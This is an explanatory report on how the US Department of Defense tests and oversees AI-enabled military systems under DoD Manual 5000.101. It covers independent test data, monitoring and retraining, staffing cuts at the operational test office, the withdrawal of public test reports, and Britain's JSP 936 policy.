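Operational testing measures how well a system works in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how test agencies must do this for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, tool or data system that runs wholly or partly on AI, and its definition of AI includes making predictions and recommendations. The manual therefore covers decision support software that the Pentagon acquires through its formal process, even though the directive on autonomy in weapons does not.

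Advisory software appears to be covered, because one clause applies to AI-enabled systems in general. A program office might make the weaker argument that it is exempt because a separate clause mentions AI that enables "autonomous decision-making".

There is a much larger gap for newer kinds of AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The rules therefore apply to a vehicle detector but not to a language model that drafts battle plans. The Maven Smart System has included both kinds of model, so an officer could see output from one that the rules cover and one that they don't on the same screen. (Oddly, the manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which are mostly a fault of generative AI.)

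Some tools may also fall outside the rules because nobody formally acquires them. Analysts sometimes build a model themselves, as NSA analysts did with SKYNET. The DASH planning tools were prototypes, and the Air Force could learn a lot from them without ever buying one.

### Test data that developers never see

The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

| Data set | Use | Do developers have it? |
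|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operational conditions | No |

The independent test set is the main protection against overfitting and data leakage. Test agencies must keep it from the developers, and it may not share examples with the other three sets. It must represent operational conditions and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Under this rule, the Dutch vehicle detector's score of 83.1 on web close-ups would not be enough, because testers would also need to try it on distant and half-hidden vehicles.

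The wording leaves some room for error. Two neighbouring frames from one drone flight count as different examples, so a careless team could put one in the training set and the other in the independent set. The independent set may also be partly or entirely synthetic, although detectors can score very differently on simulated and real images.

A model could fail on the unfamiliar examples and still get a good overall score. The manual requires testers to explain performance across the full range of operating conditions, so they should report the results on those examples separately.

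Developers can exploit even a secret test set without meaning to, by submitting repeated versions. Suppose a detector has to score at least 86.5% on 200 secret images, and every version submitted has a true accuracy of 85%. Each version has about a 32% chance of passing by luck. With five versions whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. The manual suggests enlarging the independent test set over time, which would help if testers based the final decision on the new images.

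To check for overlap, testers need access to the developers' training data. Program managers must ensure they have it, and the manual expects test organisations to help write this access into contracts. Such access may be hard to get. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog article on the GAO's findings.

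### Monitoring and re-testing under the manual

The test strategy for each system must include a plan for monitoring it in service and identifying changes that may require more testing. The program manager must decide in advance which events will trigger a new test. The manual lists new sensors, new data and a changing threat as reasons to re-evaluate performance. The Air Force missile detector, for example, failed on a different sensor.

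If developers will retrain a model, the test plan must state when and how often, and which tests will follow. Test organisations must also enable timely detection of data drift, and support automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version. These duties cover most of the steps in continual validation.

Testers must also check whether users can interpret the system's output and whether they notice and react when the system behaves unexpectedly. Such a test could reveal automation bias if it includes enough wrong recommendations.

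The manual covers the records a fielded model draws on in less detail. It requires program managers to have a strategy to stop input data from harming the model's behaviour. They could read this as covering outdated target records like the one reported in the Minab inquiry, but the manual doesn't mention such records.

The manual also sets no minimum accuracy, number of test cases or interval between tests. Some flexibility is sensible because a tool that sorts maintenance reports does not need the same test as one that suggests targets. However, a program could use only 50 cases, too few to reliably detect a serious fall in accuracy. Under the manual, tests should be scientifically rigorous, so a competent reviewer could reject such a small test. Much therefore depends on having a reviewer with the time and knowledge to do so.

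### What is binding and what is still in force

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers an earlier stage, developmental testing, in which contractors and government testers look for problems in a design before initial production or deployment. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals state what programs must do, while guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it.

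GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) mainly reviews the Pentagon's test policies, because guidance is generally optional. A team that ignores the guidebook has not necessarily broken a rule, but it needs an approved exception to ignore the manual. For programs on the operational test office's oversight list, that office's director decides whether to grant one.

Both documents still appeared on official websites in 2026. In March, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) had a page online, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, that presents the AI manual and its parent instruction. In February, the guidebook was on the list of available documents in *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. In June, it was in the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

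The manual may be revised or replaced. DOT&E announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The overhaul could finally extend the rules to generative AI, or remove requirements that slow programs down.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle reached troops without adequate testing. The armed services run most tests themselves, but DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programs, judges whether the testing is adequate and reports to Congress and the Defense Secretary.

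On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives figures from the GAO's later audit:

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 30 authorised, 45 by September 2025 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
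| Programs per civilian post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

The last row is a rough calculation, because the posts include administrative staff but not military personnel. It still suggests that the workload per person rose by about 80%, even though the list was a third shorter.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes how the changes affected the office's work. Staff who assess individual programs told the auditors that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office had less space for classified work. GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

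Defense News reported that two directorates closed, including the one that handled policy and emerging technologies. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. It is unclear how many of the remaining staff know how to test machine learning.

Programs can also bypass DOT&E through the "middle tier" of acquisition, which skips some traditional steps to field equipment sooner. In February 2026, DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its list. Its staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid operational testing. Manual 5000.101 applies whichever route a program takes, so an AI tool could be subject to the rules without anyone at DOT&E checking that its developers followed them.

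None of this shows that a particular AI model went untested, since the services' own test organisations may have examined it thoroughly. Some programs left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Defense News points out that the GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty system had reached troops unnoticed.

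The risk is probably greater for models that change often. Suppose one official follows four programs and needs a week to review each re-test. If developers update every model once a quarter, the reviews take 16 weeks a year. If they update monthly, as they might in a war, the reviews take 48 weeks. Counting programs therefore understates how much work retraining creates.

### Speed and independence

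The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to remove duplication and deliver equipment sooner. In his order, Hegseth projected savings of more than $300 million a year and promised to improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". When he announced a broader overhaul in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that soldiers also face danger when useful equipment arrives late.

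Under the old system, the average time for 79 major programs to deliver an initial capability was about 12 years, according to the GAO's 2025 review. An AI model would be obsolete several times over by then. The auditors also found that policies for the acquisition routes with most of the spending largely failed to require early involvement of testers, repeated testing, or continuous user feedback.

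They made 13 recommendations to correct this. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the recommendations (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

The GAO argued for faster testing but not for fewer testers. Its auditors wanted testers to join programs earlier and test more often, which usually takes more of the testers' time at the start. They also found that testing is often blamed for delays that began with unrealistic plans. The review did not assess Hegseth's November order for the department to reduce test oversight, because the order came after the auditors had sent their draft to the Pentagon.

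DOT&E itself supports earlier and more integrated testing. Its annual report argues that shortfalls are much cheaper to fix during development, and proposes greatly reducing or even eliminating the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. For most equipment this could avoid much repeated testing, since a measurement of an engine's fuel consumption, for example, is useful whoever makes it.

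Machine learning needs one exception to data sharing. If contractors and operational testers share all their images, developers can use them to train a model or choose between versions, and the test set is no longer independent. A program can combine its test events and still withhold one set of data from developers. The overhaul of the manuals would be an improvement for AI only if it preserved that separation.

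Critics also doubt that such a small office can do its job. Warren and Norcross quote a former Trump administration official, who warned that the office couldn't complete its legal duties with "a couple of handfuls of people". Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". The projected saving is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon later proposed for 2027, so cost alone is a weak reason for the cuts. Removing duplicated work would be a better reason, but Warren and Norcross complain that the Pentagon has given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

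### The end of public test reports

Until July 2026, anyone could read DOT&E's unclassified annual reports online. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of them, according to the watchdog group POGO. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, and readers now need a military access card to open the official collection.

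A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, because software can combine scattered remarks about one radar's performance over 25 years far more easily than a person can, and an enemy would want to know in what weather a detector fails.

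The removal came too late to protect the old reports, however, because they had been public for years and any serious adversary could have copied them. POGO found that the files themselves were still accessible on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, and has since published its own archive. The change could do more to protect future reports, but it would also keep them from outside researchers and voters.

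POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires DOT&E to give Congress an annual report in a form that does not need safeguarding, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Warren and Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the collection. Congress can still receive the reports, so the removal mainly reduces public scrutiny.

The public may have lost less information about AI than about aircraft or missiles when the reports disappeared. The 2025 report's contents page lists ten department-wide programs, including one command-and-control system, and a longer set of Army programs, but Maven is in neither group. The loss of the reports therefore does not explain why the public has no official accuracy figures for Maven, although it removed one of the few places where such figures might have appeared.

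### The Responsible AI office

A second Pentagon office supplies much of the guidance that AI testers need. Under Manual 5000.101, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must issue methods and best practices for testing AI and help develop common tools. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the officer's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing regulatory barriers to its adoption.

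The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon's AI chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the department placed the chief's office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

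The council where the armed services discuss Responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap that they could have worked on together. The council still had no charter after it resumed meeting, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026.

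The Pentagon leaves implementation to its individual services and agencies. The three people were never meant to inspect the 378 uses of AI that it counted in February, and could not have done so. The shortage of people matters more for shared methods, such as how to test a language model. If nobody works these out centrally, each service has to develop its own or go without.

The GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI use each. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, where much of the most sensitive testing would take place. The GAO cautions that the ten cases do not represent the whole department. The answers describe structures and guidance and include no accuracy scores for any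 model.

The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets new timelines for development and calls for an "AI first" force. The GAO argues that responsible development can support that aim, because soldiers will adopt a tool faster if they have good reason to trust it.

### Britain's JSP 936

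Britain puts more emphasis on making named individuals responsible. The Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. This part is a directive, so the ministry's teams have to follow it. It requires each of the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. The requirements apply from a system's planning and development to its use and withdrawal, and cover safety and security as well as performance.

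The American manual divides similar duties among program managers, test agencies and the heads of services. The British arrangement makes it easier to identify who should answer for a failure, but a senior officer still needs testers, labelled cases and time. An outsider would need the test results, or at least an independent inspector's report on them, to know whether a particular model passed a good test, because a directive or an appointment doesn't show that.

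### Action in Congress

The most relevant recent US law applies to the test office, DOT&E, as a whole and not specifically to AI. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is in force, requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Warren and Norcross argue that the GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement.

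Congress also used the 2026 appropriations process to ask DOT&E how the reorganisation had affected its testing. The office had 60 days to report but had not done so by May 2026, according to Defense News. It was analysing its workforce and workload during the GAO's audit in June.

The covering letter to that audit raises two more questions for lawmakers. One is whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. The other is whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. A permanent store could be particularly useful for AI, since testers need old images to check retrained models.

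In October the GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on coordinating AI work and building an AI workforce. Those recommendations were still open in May 2026. Even if Congress gave that order, the Pentagon would still have to write test procedures for generative AI, which its manual has excluded since 2024.
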